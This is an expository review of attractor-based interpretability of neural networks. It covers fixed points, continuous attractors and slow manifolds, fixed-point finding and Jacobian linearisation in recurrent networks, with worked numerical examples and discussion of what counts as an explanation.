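# Attractor manifolds in neural network interpretability: what they explain and what they miss in sequence models and diffusion models

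## Network states, attractors and what counts as an explanation

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, until the outputs are right, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) therefore describes trained networks as black boxes whose mechanism remains to be found. For networks that work step by step, one approach uses the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change over time under a given rule. Researchers look for the states where a network's activity settles and try to infer the computation from them. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) lists uses of this approach on recurrent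 networks, diffusion models and neural ODEs, in tasks from language, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and neuroscience.

### The state as a moving point

At any moment such a network holds a list of numbers, its state. If there are 1,000 numbers, they are the coordinates of a single point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the state space, and each step of the computation moves that point. In symbols,

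h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h(t) is the state at step t, x(t) is the input at that step, and F is the update that the weights define. Other networks change continuously, and for them the rule gives the velocity of the point: dh/dt = F(h(t), x(t)). The path that the point follows is its trajectory. In practice the two forms are close relatives, since a computer follows the continuous rule by taking many short steps.

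A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weights at every step, so anything it retains about earlier inputs must be in its state, h. Sussillo and Barak study the continuous-time version, dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + Bx. The first term makes each unit's activity decay, the second feeds the activity back through a nonlinear function φ and the weight matrix W, and the third adds the input x, weighted by the matrix B.

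A diffusion model generates images or other data by removing noise. Its core is a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean data from a noisy version. Generation starts from random noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly as the noise level falls, so the state is the unfinished image.

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) uses a neural network as the F in the continuous form. The data usually set the starting state, a numerical solver follows the trajectory for a chosen time, and the output depends on where the trajectory ends. The classifier in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) has point attractors at positions chosen before training and learns the flow around them.

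### Fixed points, attractors and basins

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. In the step-by-step form this means F(h) = h, and in the continuous form, where F is a velocity, it means F(h) = 0. Real networks don't sit exactly at fixed points, so the behaviour of nearby states matters more. Hunter (2011), in *Introduction to Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A fixed point is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it remain close forever. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, which is what people who analyse networks usually mean by "stable". In more than one dimension, a fixed point can also attract along some directions and repel along others, in which case it is called a saddle.

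One equation with a single number as its state shows most of what is needed:

dx/dt = x − x³.

Here x is the state, and there is no input. The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1, where the velocity is zero. Between 0 and 1 the velocity is positive (at 0.5 it is 0.375), so the state moves right, towards 1. Above 1 the velocity is negative and the state moves back. The negative side is the mirror image, so −1 and 1 are stable and 0 is unstable. The slope of x − x³ at a fixed point determines how fast a small displacement shrinks or grows. At the two stable points the slope is −2 and the displacement shrinks roughly as e^(−2t). At the unstable point the slope is 1 and it grows roughly as e^t.

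An attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach and then stay in. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) also requires it to be the smallest such set, which excludes states that the system merely passes through. The basin of an attractor is all the states that end up in it. In the example, the basin of 1 is every positive number and the basin of −1 is every negative number. The point 0 lies in neither basin and separates them, so although nothing settles there, its position determines which attractor each starting state reaches. In large networks, saddles often have this role.

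A system with two attractors can store one bit. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) uses such a memory as its basic illustration. The output should match the sign of the most recent input pulse, and a large enough pulse carries the state over the saddle into the other basin. Adding an input u to the equation imitates this, giving dx/dt = x − x³ + u. If the state starts at −1, a pulse of u = 0.5 pushes it to the right, and it needs about five units of time to reach 0. If the pulse ends after four units, the state slides back to −1 and the memory is unchanged. If the pulse lasts six units, the state continues to 1 and stays there after the pulse ends.

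Attractors can be larger than a single point. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state keeps going around, which suits a network that has to produce a rhythm. On a chaotic attractor, tiny differences between states grow. Fixed points can also form attracting lines or rings, which can store a continuous quantity such as an angle. Such shapes are called manifolds, which are spaces that look close up like ordinary flat space of some dimension, as a ring looks like a line and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. Khona and Fiete observe that attractor manifolds usually have far fewer dimensions than the state space around them. This is much of their appeal for interpretability, because a few points or a curve are easier to understand than the movements of a thousand numbers.

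A system's parameters determine which attractors it has. Hunter treats the example as one member of the family dx/dt = μx − x³, where μ is a constant. When μ is positive, there are two stable points, at ±√μ, and an unstable point between them at 0. As μ falls to zero, the three merge into one stable point at 0, which remains for negative μ, so the system can no longer store a bit.

### Autonomous and driven dynamics

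The dynamics of a network are autonomous when the input is absent or constant, so that the same rule applies at every moment, and driven when the input keeps changing. The ordinary definition of an attractor applies to the autonomous case, because changing the input can move or remove the fixed points. In the example, holding u at 0.2 instead of 0 moves the three fixed points to about −0.88, −0.21 and 1.09, so a state at −0.1, which would have gone to −1, now goes to 1.09. Holding u at 0.5 leaves only one fixed point, near 1.19. If u changes from step to step, the point the state is moving towards also changes, and the state may never settle. *Spatiotemporal Computations of an Excitable and Plastic Brain* makes the general point that the attractors of a driven system depend on both the system and its input.

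Treating time as an extra coordinate of the state does not solve this problem. Hunter shows that this turns a time-varying system into an autonomous one, but the time coordinate always advances, so the enlarged system has no fixed points. The problem arises for diffusion models even without an outside input, because their update changes with the noise level. One can freeze the noise level and look for states that the update at that level leaves unchanged (frozen-time fixed points), but the model moves on to the next level before it has settled. Mathematicians have defined attractors for time-varying systems as sets that move over time, though this theory is much younger than the one for autonomous systems.

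The usual remedy is to hold the input constant. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* used inputs that were constant within each period of a task (stimulus, memory, response) and treated each period as a separate autonomous system with its own fixed points. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* gave its networks a blank input, with no odour and no reward, until the activity converged. Khona and Fiete allow a looser condition for brain circuits, which they call effectively autonomous if their inputs are steady over the relevant time and do not favour some of the candidate attractor states over others. How reasonable these approaches are depends on the task. A memory network spends most of its time between pulses, when its autonomous dynamics are its actual dynamics. But a network that reads text receives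 a new word at every step, so its input is hardly ever constant.

A second restriction is that an attractor describes long-run behavior. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, noted that mathematicians had not agreed on the most useful definition, and proposed one based on where trajectories go as time tends to infinity. A set counts as an attractor if a randomly chosen starting state has some positive chance of converging to it, and if no smaller closed set inside it attracts practically the same starting states. Milnor did not require stability. In one of his examples, every state on a circle eventually approaches a single point, although states just past that point must first travel all the way round. The definitions he compared differ mainly over such cases. They all concern the long run, as does Khona and Fiete's definition, which includes the word "eventually".

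Networks, however, stop after a finite number of steps. In the example, a state that starts at 0.01 has reached only 0.20 after three units of time, and it needs more than five to reach 0.9. An output taken at time three therefore comes from the transient, the part of the path before the state settles. The attractor still predicts this output correctly if it depends only on the sign of x, because the state never crosses 0. But if the output depends on the size of x, the attractor gives a value of 1 when the network's value is 0.20. With more dimensions, the path can contribute more to the computation, and Pellegrino and Chadwick object that fixed points can leave out dynamics that are crucial to it.

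### Three standards for an explanation

Suppose an analyst finds two attractors in a network trained to remember one bit. The finding could mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the last.

An analyst may record many network states and find that they collect around two points. This is a useful description of where activity goes, but it is weak evidence about the network's own dynamics. Khona and Fiete point out that activity can stay within a few dimensions because the inputs do, and that even a quick return after a disturbance can come from the way inputs project into a circuit, without any feedback inside it. They regard each sign as necessary but not sufficient. Their decisive criterion is that the same states persist across a wide range of conditions, including when the input that could have placed the activity there is gone.

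An explanation may predict outputs on new inputs. The two-basin account above predicts that a four-unit pulse will leave the memory unchanged and a six-unit pulse will flip it, whether or not training included pulses of either length. Sussillo and Barak ran a comparable test on a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits. The task used full-size pulses, and they tried a range of smaller ones. As the pulses grew, the trajectories passed closer to a saddle, until the state switched to the new memory. This is good evidence that the saddle plays a part in the transition, but successful prediction does not always mean that the dynamics are right. Versteeg and colleagues note that a model fitted to recordings of neurons can reproduce the activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics, and that models with invented features often score better than models without them. Artificial networks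 are easier to check because their equations are known exactly, but an account based on a few attractors still simplifies those equations, and it can predict outputs correctly while misdescribing how the network produces them.

An explanation may instead name a mechanism whose alteration changes the output as predicted. In the family dx/dt = μx − x³, the term μx is the feedback that keeps the state away from 0. If a network stores its bit in this way, weakening the corresponding feedback until μ is negative should make every memory fade, and pushing the state from one side of 0 to the other should flip the output. If the network still remembers as before after these changes, the account is wrong, even if its earlier predictions were accurate. Such a change to a network's state or weights is called an intervention. Sussillo and Barak's test falls slightly short of this standard because they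 varied the input. Khona and Fiete describe a stronger test in mice. While a mouse holds a choice in mind for about a second, activity in a premotor area (a region that prepares movements) approaches one of two states. When experimenters disturbed this activity, it either recovered or jumped to the opposite state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong movement.

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about when a dynamical model explains a phenomenon rather than just redescribing it. Kaplan and Craver argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that some good dynamical explanations do not meet this requirement. She counts them as minimal model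 explanations, which show why systems that differ in their details behave alike. In interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are closer to Kaplan and Craver. They argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation should identify the causal process behind the behaviour and be falsifiable.

Ross's point partly holds for attractors. A hundred networks with different weights may all have the same two basins, and the basins would then explain why all of them can store a bit better than any one network's weights would. But the claim that a particular network uses its basins is still causal, and an intervention can test it. Under the third standard, a saddle or a direction in state space can therefore count as a mechanism if changing it has the predicted effect on the output, even without an account of every unit. Finding attractors in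 a trained network meets the first standard almost by definition, at least for the inputs held constant during the search. Which of the three standards do attractor analyses meet when the input changes at every step, or when the network stops before it has settled?

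## Continuous attractors and the slow manifolds that approximate them

The memory in the previous section stored a single bit, but many tasks require a network to hold a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal is facing or a running total of evidence. A network with separate stable points would have to round such a quantity to the nearest stable point. A continuous attractor avoids this rounding because the network's state can settle anywhere along a line, a ring or a surface.

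*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) defines a continuous attractor by two conditions. Every state on the manifold must be a fixed point, and each fixed point must be stable against displacements off the manifold but neutrally stable along it, so that a state pushed along the manifold neither comes back nor moves further. When the state has several coordinates, the Jacobian (the matrix of the best linear approximation near a state) replaces the slope used for dx/dt = x − x³. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which displacements in particular directions grow or shrink. A continuous attractor of dimension l has l eigenvalues equal to zero, one for each direction along it, and all its other eigenvalues have negative real parts.

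### A line attractor made of two units

The smallest example that Ságodi and colleagues give is a network of two units:

dx/dt = −x + max(0, Wx + b), with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and b = (1, 1).

Written out, this is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁).

Each unit decays, receives a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other. As long as both values are below 1, they change at the same rate, 1 − x₁ − x₂. This rate is zero wherever x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the fixed points fill the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Off the segment, the sum x₁ + x₂ returns to 1 with an error that shrinks as e^(−2t), while the difference x₁ − x₂ stays constant. The eigenvalues are therefore −2 across the segment and 0 along it. A state that starts at (0.7, 0.5) settles at (0.6, 0.4), where the difference is still 0.2.

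The same line can add up inputs. An input that adds u to the first unit's rate of change and subtracts u from the second's changes the difference between the units at a rate of 2u and leaves their sum unchanged. If u is 0.05 for three units of time, the difference grows by 0.3 and stays there when the input ends. Ságodi and colleagues describe such inputs as clicks on two channels that push the state in opposite directions, so its position records the difference between the two click counts. Because the segment has ends, it can only record differences up to a limit.

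### How little it takes to destroy the line

Raising the first entry of b from 1 to 1.01 changes the velocities to 1.01 − x₁ − x₂ and 1 − x₁ − x₂, which cannot both be zero. The sum x₁ + x₂ settles at 1.005, where x₁ rises by 0.005 per unit of time and x₂ falls at the same rate. The state drifts to the end of the segment and stops at (1.01, 0), the only fixed point left, so a 1% change in one parameter has replaced a continuum of memories with a single state.

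If each unit instead inhibits the other 1% more strongly, the eigenvalue along the line becomes 0.01 rather than 0. The middle of the line becomes a saddle and the two ends become stable, so the network can store only one bit. If the inhibition is 1% weaker, the eigenvalue is −0.01 and every state drifts slowly towards the middle. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that a small random change to the four weights destroys the line with probability 1, leaving one stable point with probability 3/4 and two stable points with a saddle between them with probability 1/4.

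A system is structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can change its behaviour in kind. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is structurally stable, since adding 0.01 to its right-hand side only shifts its three fixed points slightly. Continuous attractors are structurally unstable, which neuroscientists call the fine-tuning problem. Synapses fluctuate all the time, so a brain could not keep its weights at the exact values that a line of fixed points needs. The problem is just as serious for artificial networks, because training moves the weights in finite, noisy steps, and there is no reason to expect it to stop exactly on a set of weights that has probability zero.

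Ring models, which neuroscientists use to represent angles, are equally fragile. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) found that a network with only a handful of neurons could hold a continuous heading, as the fruit fly's seems to, if it was precisely tuned. When Ságodi and colleagues added small random numbers to the weights of a six-neuron version, the ring broke into 2 to 12 isolated fixed points. In another standard model, a network of N neurons has N separate stable points on its ring even before it is perturbed, and a third model has a true ring only in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Under the literal definition, probably no trained network or brain contains a continuous attractor.

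### Why a slow manifold remains

The reply to this objection starts with the two-unit example, where the small change removes the fixed points but hardly moves the line. States still approach the line at the old rate of 2, then drift slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues show that this holds generally if the original attractor is normally hyperbolic, which means that the pull towards the manifold is clearly faster than any movement along it, everywhere on the manifold. The original two-unit line meets this condition, with a rate of 2 across it and 0 along it.

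The persistent manifold theorem, which goes back to Fenichel's 1971 work, then applies. It covers a connected manifold of fixed points that is normally hyperbolic and compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). If the equations are smooth and the change to them is small enough, of size ε, the changed system has a manifold of the same shape at a distance of order ε from the original. This slow manifold still attracts nearby states. States on it move along it at a speed of order ε and stay on it unless they leave through an edge. In the example, the slow manifold is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.005, which lies about 0.0035 from the original and along which the state moves at about 0.007 (0.005 in each coordinate). Much of the literature uses "attractor manifold" for both the ideal object and the approximation.

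The basic theorem does not cover the two-unit network because the function max(0, ·) has a corner at zero. Ságodi and colleagues therefore rely on an extension that requires the line to attract states from everywhere, as it does here. The theorem also does not specify how small a disturbance must be to count as "sufficiently small" in a given network. In the model whose ring is exact only for infinitely many neurons, a large enough finite network counts as a small disturbance of the infinite one, but very small networks lost the ring and kept only a slow plane.

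The theorem also limits what can happen on a ring after a small change. Typically, either stable points and saddles alternate around the ring and each state drifts to a neighbouring stable point, or the ring has no fixed points and is a slow limit cycle.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a slow manifold is attracting and normally hyperbolic, and the greatest speed along it is η, then some change to the equations, nowhere larger than η, turns it into a true continuous attractor. The proof subtracts the drift in a thin layer around the manifold. The greatest drift speed therefore measures how far a network is from a true continuous attractor, though in a looser sense than the theorem's. The theorem needs a change that is small in both its values and its slopes, whereas the converse limits only the values. The converse also does not show that any setting of the network's own weights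 would produce the change.

The last step concerns memory. A state that moves at speed η or less cannot get further than ηt in time t. Averaged over all starting points on the manifold, the error of the memory is therefore at most

t × (greatest drift speed).

In the two-unit example, the error after ten units of time is about 0.07, or 5% of the length of the line. This equals the bound because the drift has the same speed almost everywhere. After 200 units of time, the bound exceeds the length of the line and is no longer informative.

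By the long-run definitions of the previous section, the altered two-unit network has one attractor, the point (1.01, 0). A state in the middle of the line needs about 100 units of time to reach the end, so in a task that lasts ten units the network stops before it settles, and the slow manifold correctly predicts its behavior. An analyst who reported only the attractor would wrongly predict that the network forgets everything. Ságodi and colleagues similarly argue that if an animal's working memory has to last for tens of seconds, a drift that takes 1,000 seconds has no practical effect.

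### Rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues' theory covers systems near a continuous attractor. They state that it does not exclude good solutions far from one, and they trained recurrent networks to see which solutions appear. In one task, the network received an angular velocity at each of 256 steps and had to output the sine and cosine of the accumulated angle. In the other, which lasted 512 steps, it received a target position on a circle and had to indicate that position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They tested plain recurrent networks with three activation functions, as well as two gated architectures, the LSTM and the GRU, which learn how much of the state to overwrite at each step. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units (the LSTMs had half as many, to match the number of parameters). They trained ten networks for each combination, adding noise to the state during training.

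To find the slow manifold, they let each network run without input for 16 times the length of a trial and kept the slow parts of its trajectories. They report that every solution had a slow manifold with the same shape as the stored variable. For a single angle, this was usually a ring with alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied widely between networks. A less common solution was a slow doughnut-shaped surface on which the state kept circling. When the task involved two angles, the slow manifold was also doughnut-shaped, as the theory predicts.

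Over 256 time steps, the length used in training, the pattern of fixed points made little difference. The average error in the velocity task stayed below the bound given by the greatest drift speed, and networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well. Over longer times, the error depended on the pattern. If a ring has eight evenly spaced stable points, a stored angle eventually moves to the nearest of them, so the final error is at most 22.5 degrees and averages 11.25. With 20 stable points, it is at most 9 degrees and averages 4.5. In the trained networks, the long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. On a limit cycle, the stored angle can end up anywhere, so the error can reach 180 degrees.

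This is good evidence of the predictive kind, since two measurements on a network's slow manifold, its greatest speed and its number of fixed points, predict how well the network remembers at two different timescales. It is weaker evidence that networks in general store angles in this way, because the set-up favoured rings. Ságodi and colleagues list four conditions under which a solution must lie near a continuous attractor:

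- activity and memory content correspond smoothly and almost one to one;
- the content drifts at a limited speed;
- the memory withstands noise in the state;
- the memory withstands small changes to the dynamics.

Training with noise pushes networks towards meeting the last two conditions. The outputs were also linear functions of the state, which further restricts the possible solutions because a memory carried by oscillations may need a nonlinear readout. A network that passes its memory down a chain of units, as if there were no feedback, violates the first condition. The search also selected slow states whose outputs lay closest to the target circle, which favoured finding a ring. The rings describe the networks without input, so they apply directly to the waiting period of the second task but less directly to the first task, in which a new velocity arrives at every step.

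### Continuous attractors without symmetry

Classical models have a continuum of resting states because of their symmetry. Every neuron has the same pattern of connections, shifted around the ring, so a network that can rest in one position can rest in all of them. Recorded neurons and the weights of trained networks are much less regular. In *Learning to represent continuous variables in heterogeneous neural networks*, Darshan and Rivkind (2022) developed a theory of manifold attractors for trained networks with irregular connections. They found that a continuous range of memories emerges even when training uses only a small set of values. Ságodi and colleagues cite this as another case in which training on sampled points produces an approximate continuous attractor.

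Darshan and Rivkind also found that if the geometry of the representation is too complex, the manifold attracts less strongly and may become unstable. Instability would remove the condition that the persistence argument depends on. Ságodi and colleagues observed this kind of instability in ten-unit networks that they built by prescribing the fixed points and their stability at three places on a ring. States displaced by 0.01 within the plane of the ring returned to it, but displacements of only 0.00001 out of the plane typically grew until the state left the ring. A plot of the fixed points would have looked like a ring attractor, even though tiny noise out of the plane would typically have erased the memory.

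### Spectral submanifolds

Analysts usually identify a slow manifold by collecting states whose speed is below a threshold, which they choose by judgement. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that needs no threshold. It starts from a fixed point and the directions in which the system, linearised at that point, moves most slowly. These directions span a flat subspace, and trajectories of the linearised system that start in it never leave. The spectral submanifold is the curved counterpart of this subspace in the full nonlinear system. It is the smoothest surface that is tangent to the subspace at the fixed point and that trajectories starting on it never leave.

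The word "smoothest" is needed because many surfaces meet the other requirements. Take dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −2.5y. Every curve y = c|x|^2.5 consists of trajectories and is tangent to the x-axis at the origin, but only y = 0 has a third derivative there. That line is the spectral submanifold. In general, a spectral submanifold exists and is unique if no low-order whole-number combination of the chosen eigenvalues equals one of the remaining ones. It extends beyond the region where the linear approximation is accurate, so it can contain further fixed points. Marraffa and colleagues fit it to simulated trajectories and obtain a polynomial equation in one or two variables that they use in place of the whole network.

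They applied the method to two networks that had become standard examples. The first is a 100-unit decision-making network that Mante, Sussillo and colleagues had explained in 2013 with a line attractor. When its sensory input is off, the supposed line is the slowest one-dimensional spectral submanifold of a stable fixed point, so all the states on it converge to that point. The second is the 256-unit network from *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, which remembers an angle using what its analysts called a ring attractor. Marraffa and colleagues found a loop made of one stable point, one unstable point and the two trajectories from the unstable point to the stable one. The loop is normally hyperbolic and survives small changes to the network, which a ring of fixed points would not. If left alone for long enough, though, the network would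 give the same angle for almost every stimulus.

In both approaches, a ring attractor in a trained network is typically a robust closed curve with a few fixed points on it. Spectral submanifolds add an explicit equation for the movement along the curve, although the fit was less exact for the ring (a trajectory error of about 0.1) than for the decision network with its input on (about 0.03). The definition of a spectral submanifold does not require this movement to be slow compared with the task. States can traverse even the slowest spectral submanifold of a stable point in a few steps, which would make the curve useless as a memory, so an analyst who finds one still has to measure the drift.

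### Does a flatter ring make a better memory?

If training only ever produces approximations, the architecture may influence how good they are. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested a mechanism that neuroscientists observe in many parts of the cortex, in which the pooled activity of a population divides the response of each neuron. Leaving out noise and time constants, their network follows

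dR/dt = −R + (J f(R) + I) / (η + G)

dG/dt = −G + W f(R).

R is the activity that holds the memory, I is the input, J and W are weights, f is the activation function and η is a positive constant (here unrelated to drift speed). G tracks the overall activity, so the divisor grows with R and limits the feedback.

Gu and colleagues used close variants of Ságodi and colleagues' two tasks and the same three network sizes. In the velocity task, about 90% of their networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. The criterion was lenient, since a "ring" had to cover only a quarter of the circle. The GRUs and LSTMs did not learn the memory task, so they could not be compared on it. In that task, the fixed points of Gu and colleagues' networks were mostly marginal, meaning that the largest eigenvalue was within 0.001 of neutral. How close this is to a continuous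 attractor again depends on the time allowed. If each step multiplies a displacement by 0.999, about two thirds of it remains after 400 steps, the longest delay in the task, but only about 13% remains after 2,048.

As a control, Gu and colleagues retrained the networks with subtraction in place of division. In the velocity task, the ring then broke up into many stable points, and they concluded that division is essential for keeping it intact under changing input. But the subtractive networks were about as accurate as the others, and in some cases slightly more accurate. The networks evidently did not need an intact ring to do the task over its trained length, which fits the finding by Ságodi and colleagues that networks with different patterns of fixed points can perform equally well over that length.

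The difference appeared when Gu and colleagues ran the velocity task for about 2,000 steps. Nothing corrected small errors on the flat rings, so the errors accumulated and those networks' accuracy kept falling. The broken rings rounded each angle to a nearby stable point, which reduced precision somewhat at the start but then kept the error bounded.

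## Finding fixed points and linearising around them

Ságodi and colleagues located slow manifolds by letting trained networks run for a long time. Running a network forwards leads to its stable points, and running it backwards leads to points that repel in every direction, but neither leads to saddles, which repel along some directions whichever way time runs. Saddles often separate the basins, so without finding them, an analyst cannot explain how a network switches between memories. Sussillo and Barak solved this by treating the search as a minimisation problem, and papers from 2026 still use their method.

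### The procedure

For a network of N units that updates in discrete steps, the usual form of the method is:

1. Choose an input x and hold it constant.
2. Run the network on ordinary examples and pick some of the states it visits as seeds.
3. Starting from each seed, adjust the state h to make q(h) = (1/N) |h − F(h, x)|² as small as possible.
4. Keep the resulting states whose q is below a threshold, and merge duplicates.
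5. Compute the Jacobian at each of them.
6. Use its eigenvalues and eigenvectors to work out which inputs the network retains near that state, and for how long.

The function q is the mean squared change per unit in one update, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search leaves the weights unchanged. For continuous-time networks, where F is a velocity, Sussillo and Barak use q = ½|F(h)|², which has the form of kinetic energy.

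Minimising q finds unstable fixed points that simulation misses, as the equation dx/dt = x − x³ shows. A simulation that starts at 0.4 moves to the stable point 1. Minimising q = ½(x − x³)² from 0.4, or from any other start between −0.58 and 0.58, leads to the unstable point 0. In the 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, Sussillo and Barak used 600 seeds and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The other two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

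The search can also stop where q is small but not zero. With a constant input of 0.5, the equation has only one fixed point, near 1.19, yet q has a second minimum at −0.58, where the velocity is 0.115. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum a ghost, because two fixed points merged and disappeared there. A ghost can still slow the state. At an input of 0.39, just above the value at which the two points disappear, the state takes about 30 units of time to move from −1 to 0 and spends most of that time near the ghost.

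### Reading the Jacobian

Near a fixed point, let Δh be the displacement of the state from that point and let x now stand for the difference between the actual input and the constant one. The linearised update is

Δh(t) = J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t).

The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, describes how a small change in the state alters the next state, and the input Jacobian, J_inp, describes how a small change in the input alters it. Because the system is linear, the effects of successive inputs simply add up, and one can follow each input separately. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, write the effect of an input after k further steps as

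J_rec^k J_inp x = Σ λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ_a of J_rec, each with a right eigenvector r_a and a left eigenvector ℓ_a. The product ℓ_a · J_inp x is a single number, the amount of the input that the network picks up in mode a. The right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the network stores that amount, and λ_a^k is the fraction that remains after k steps.

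The two eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. Take

J_rec = [1, 0.5; 0, 0.5].

For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). Suppose an input displaces the state by (0, 1), at right angles to the storage direction. The displacement becomes (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), and approaches (1, 0), so the network retains the input in full. A displacement of (1, −1) does have a component along the storage direction, but its product with (1, 1) is zero, and it halves at every step until nothing is left. An analyst who looked only at the direction of a line attractor would therefore get both inputs wrong. (Studies of decision-making call the left eigenvector of the slowest mode the selection vector.)

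In discrete time an eigenvalue is a factor per step, so the neutral value is 1, not 0 as in the continuous equations of the previous section. To turn an eigenvalue into a duration, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set its decay equal to an exponential, |λ|^t = e^(−t/τ). Taking logarithms gives ln|λ| = −1/τ, and hence the time constant

τ = 1/|ln|λ||.

After τ steps, a decaying mode retains about 37% of its input. Small differences near 1 matter a great deal over a sequence of 175 steps, which is about the average length in words of the restaurant and business reviews in one of their datasets:

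| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Share of an input left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |
| 1.001 | 1,000.5 | 119% |

An eigenvalue of 0.999 thus belongs to an integration mode, a direction in which the linearised network adds up inputs with very little decay. The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Because of the absolute value, a slowly growing mode has almost the same time constant as a slowly decaying one.

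The linear approximation is better for identifying such modes than for replacing the network. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised a text classifier around the fixed point nearest to each state, the error after one step was around 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps until the linearised trajectories diverged from the original ones, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original.

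### The input, the seeds and the threshold

The first three choices in the procedure all affect which points an analyst finds. The constant input matters most because it defines the system under study. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying the frequency. With the matching input on, they found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. These fixed points did not exist without the input. Each had two unstable directions with complex eigenvalues, whose imaginary part agreed closely with the target frequency, so the linearisation explained the oscillation's frequency even though the state circled far from the fixed point.

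They set the input to zero for the three-bit memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did the same for text classifiers, although the input to these is rarely constant. They repeated their linearisation with the average word vector instead and got the same results. But the average vector was almost exactly zero, so this was a weak test of whether the choice of input matters.

The seeds determine how much of the state space the search covers. q usually has many minima, but each run finds only one, and no number of runs proves that the list is complete. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, say the approach has no guarantees but has been useful in many applications. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six seeds for each of two rhythms: the average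 activity during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies of it. This is a reasonable way to find a fixed point near the average, but it gives little information about the rest of the state space.

Thresholds vary widely. The rhythm study accepted points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, while *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) used 10⁻⁸. *JEDI* (2026) used 10⁻¹⁵ for a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some authors average the squared changes over units and others sum them, and summing makes q a hundred times larger in a 100-unit network. Converting q into a speed and multiplying by the length of the task is more informative. With the averaged form, a q of 10⁻⁸ means that a typical unit changes by 0.0001 per step, or by at most about 0.02 over 175 steps if the speed stays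 the same.

A threshold on q that is too strict can hide the mechanism. In the two-unit network of the previous section, a 1% change in one parameter left a slow line on which each coordinate moved at a speed of 0.005. On that line, q = ½(0.005² + 0.005²) = 0.000025. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ keeps the whole line, whereas 10⁻⁸ removes all of it except the fixed point at its end.

Sussillo and Barak faced the same trade-off in a 100-unit network that had to output the average of the last two input pulses. The network stored the two values on a plane of slow points. They tried cutoffs from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ and chose 10⁻¹⁰ for their linear approximation, because stricter cutoffs covered too little of the plane and looser ones made the approximation less accurate. When they added noise to the weights, q rose at every slow point, but the plane stayed in roughly the same place and the network still performed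 the task with a mean squared error below 0.01.

At a ghost, where q has a minimum above zero, the Jacobian must have a neutral direction, since otherwise a small step could reduce q further. A neutral eigenvalue at a single ghost is therefore poor evidence for a line attractor. A continuous row of slow points, with the neutral direction running along it, is much better evidence.

### Neutral directions and the Hartman–Grobman theorem

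The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearising around hyperbolic fixed points, which have no neutral directions (no eigenvalue has magnitude 1 in discrete time, or real part 0 in continuous time). Near such a point, the full system behaves like its linearisation up to a continuous distortion of the coordinates. The theorem does not apply to line attractors, because every point on one has a neutral direction.

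Linearisation can mislead when the slope at a fixed point is 0. The equations dx/dt = 0, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x³ all have such a fixed point at x = 0, so linearisation predicts that a state at 0.1 will stay there. It does in the first system, but in the second it falls to 0.05 after 150 units of time, and in the third it reaches infinity after 50. The Jacobian at 0 is the same in all three, so we can't use it to tell whether a stored value will persist, decay or grow without bound.

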